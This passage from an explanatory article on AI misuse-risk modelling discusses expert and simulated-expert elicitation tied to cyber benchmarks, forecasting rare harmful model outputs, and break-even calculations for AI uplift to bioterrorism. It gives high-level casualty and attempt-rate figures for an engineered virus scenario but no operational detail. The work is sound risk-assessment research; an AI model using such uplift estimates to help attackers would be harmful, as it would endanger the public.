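To connect the models to test results, the team asked experts how each quantity would change if an AI could solve a given benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then estimated again. A single scenario, ransomware against small companies, could take up to 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons and ranges.

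The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, and the gap in their estimates of quantities widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Simulated experts may therefore be useful for estimating the probability of success,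 but they are a poor substitute for humans on attack rates, where the humans are least certain.

Seven of the nine models showed more risk with the AI of October 2025 than without it. The apparent fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, is partly an artefact. The simulated experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's and left out the extreme losses that had raised the baseline average.

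Phishing had the largest increase, although neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of deceiving people. The phishing estimate therefore depends on the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI, even though it is formally tied to a hacking score. The risk models also can't measure progress beyond the hardest task in each benchmark, which matters now that new AI systems are beating the older public tests.

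SaferAI recommends against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and presents them as a way for experts to pinpoint where they disagree. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), argues that AI risk models have to rely heavily on expert judgement at first because there are few precedents. It notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement, and expresses the hope that benchmarks and uplift trials can gradually replace it in AI risk models.

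### Rare answers and rare attackers

Developers can estimate one of the missing quantities statistically, without expert judgement. A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before release, while users later send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a way to predict failures at the larger scale. The method first estimates each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour, even if that chance is one in a million.

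The highest elicitation probability in a sample of requests tends to rise as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues found that this rise is predictable, in line with extreme value theory, so they could fit a trend to the highest values in a small sample and extend it. This way, they predicted the emergence of several harmful behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

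The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones. A large sample of ordinary chemistry questions will contain some that get a harmful answer, and the trend can show how likely the worst of them is to get one. But a terrorist who spends months planning an attack may ask questions unlike any in the sample. The method also can't show who reads the answers. If a request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and users send it ten million times, the developer should expect about ten harmful answers. Whether any of them reaches someone who wants to kill people depends on the attempt rate, which these data don't include.

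### Is a guessed attack rate worse than none?

The most serious objection to risk models is that they make guesses look like measurements. A yearly risk of "1.05%" looks like a careful count, but one of its factors has a hundredfold range. People are bad at telling a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Righetti notes that two analysts who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions.

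Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't list all the catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities, and that they tend to infer future risks only from past ones. They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios before anyone assigns numbers to them.

Defenders of risk models reply that people who refuse to guess an attack rate often assume one anyway. Suppose a suite's overall score is a weighted average of its class scores, and readers treat it as a measure of added harm. The weight of each class then has to be proportional to attempts times harm per success, so for any two classes

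$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\cdot\frac{h_2}{h_1}$$

where $w$ is the weight, $a$ the number of attempts and $h$ the harm per success. Anyone who sets the weights and has a view about the harm has thereby set the ratio of the attempt rates.

An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026), for example, urges AI companies to give conventional terrorist threats about as much priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. By Righetti's central estimates, releasing an engineered virus would kill 500,000 people on average (a 20% chance of 2.5 million deaths). If a successful bombing kills 50, giving the two equal weight in a total-harm score implies 10,000 attempted bombings for every attempt with a virus. That ratio may well be right, and it gives both sides a specific number to debate, although the piece is about companies' priorities and doesn't propose a formula.

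A capability threshold can also contain unstated assumptions about attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends a lower capability threshold for misuse when anyone can download a model than when it stays on its developer's servers, because well-resourced users can retrain a downloadable model and because its deployment and potential attackers are riskier. This is sensible, but how much lower the threshold should be depends on how many more attackers there are and how much more they could do.

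The reply doesn't work against every refusal to guess an attack rate. A claim that a model has a capability needs no attack rate, and neither does a table that only lists the score for each class. A conclusion can also be stated in words. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, for example, concludes that more wars and violence outside great-power conflict would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Such a judgement avoids false precision but is too vague to show whether that harm deserves more of a test budget than ransomware does.

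A break-even calculation avoids much of the dispute by working out how often people would have to try for the threat to matter, instead of estimating how often they will try. In Righetti's scenario, the AI adds 10 percentage points to a graduate's chance of making the virus. About 26% of people who can make the virus get past the practical obstacles, and a release kills 500,000 people on average. The AI therefore adds about 13,000 expected deaths per attempt by a graduate. If a developer regards 1,000 added deaths a year as unacceptable, the break-even rate is one attempt every 13 years among 20 million graduates, or about 0.004 attempts per million graduates a year.

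Nearly all of Righetti's range for the attempt rate, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, lies above the break-even rate. Someone who accepts the other estimates can therefore conclude that the AI needs safeguards without knowing whether the true rate is 0.01 or 0.1. If the break-even rate were in the middle of the range, the same calculation would show that the evidence can't settle the decision. Either way, the calculation is more useful than a single estimate of deaths.

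### Predictions that events can check

Guessed rates for very rare attacks are hard to trust because checking them against events takes too long. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic at 0.15% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without an epidemic would have a probability of 98.5% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, which is barely evidence for the first. Even a century without one would be only about 2.4 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second.

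Judgements about how an attack will happen are easier to check. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may occur. A single attack could test many of these predictions at once and show whether analysts had imagined the right kind of attacker and the right weaknesses. Test makers could use such predictions to choose scenarios, then correct their suites if an attack contradicts the predictions.

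However, they are a poor basis for weights. The first attack would provide very little evidence about how often others will follow, and predictions about its details can't be proven wrong until it happens.

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting the parts of a risk model that change every year. A developer could publish a forecast of how many accounts it will ban for seeking help with weapons, or how many novices will finish the next laboratory trial, and later check it against the results. Active Site's researchers expected nearly eight times as many people with access to AI to finish the core tasks as did, so anyone who used their forecast in a risk model could have corrected the model as soon as the trial ended.
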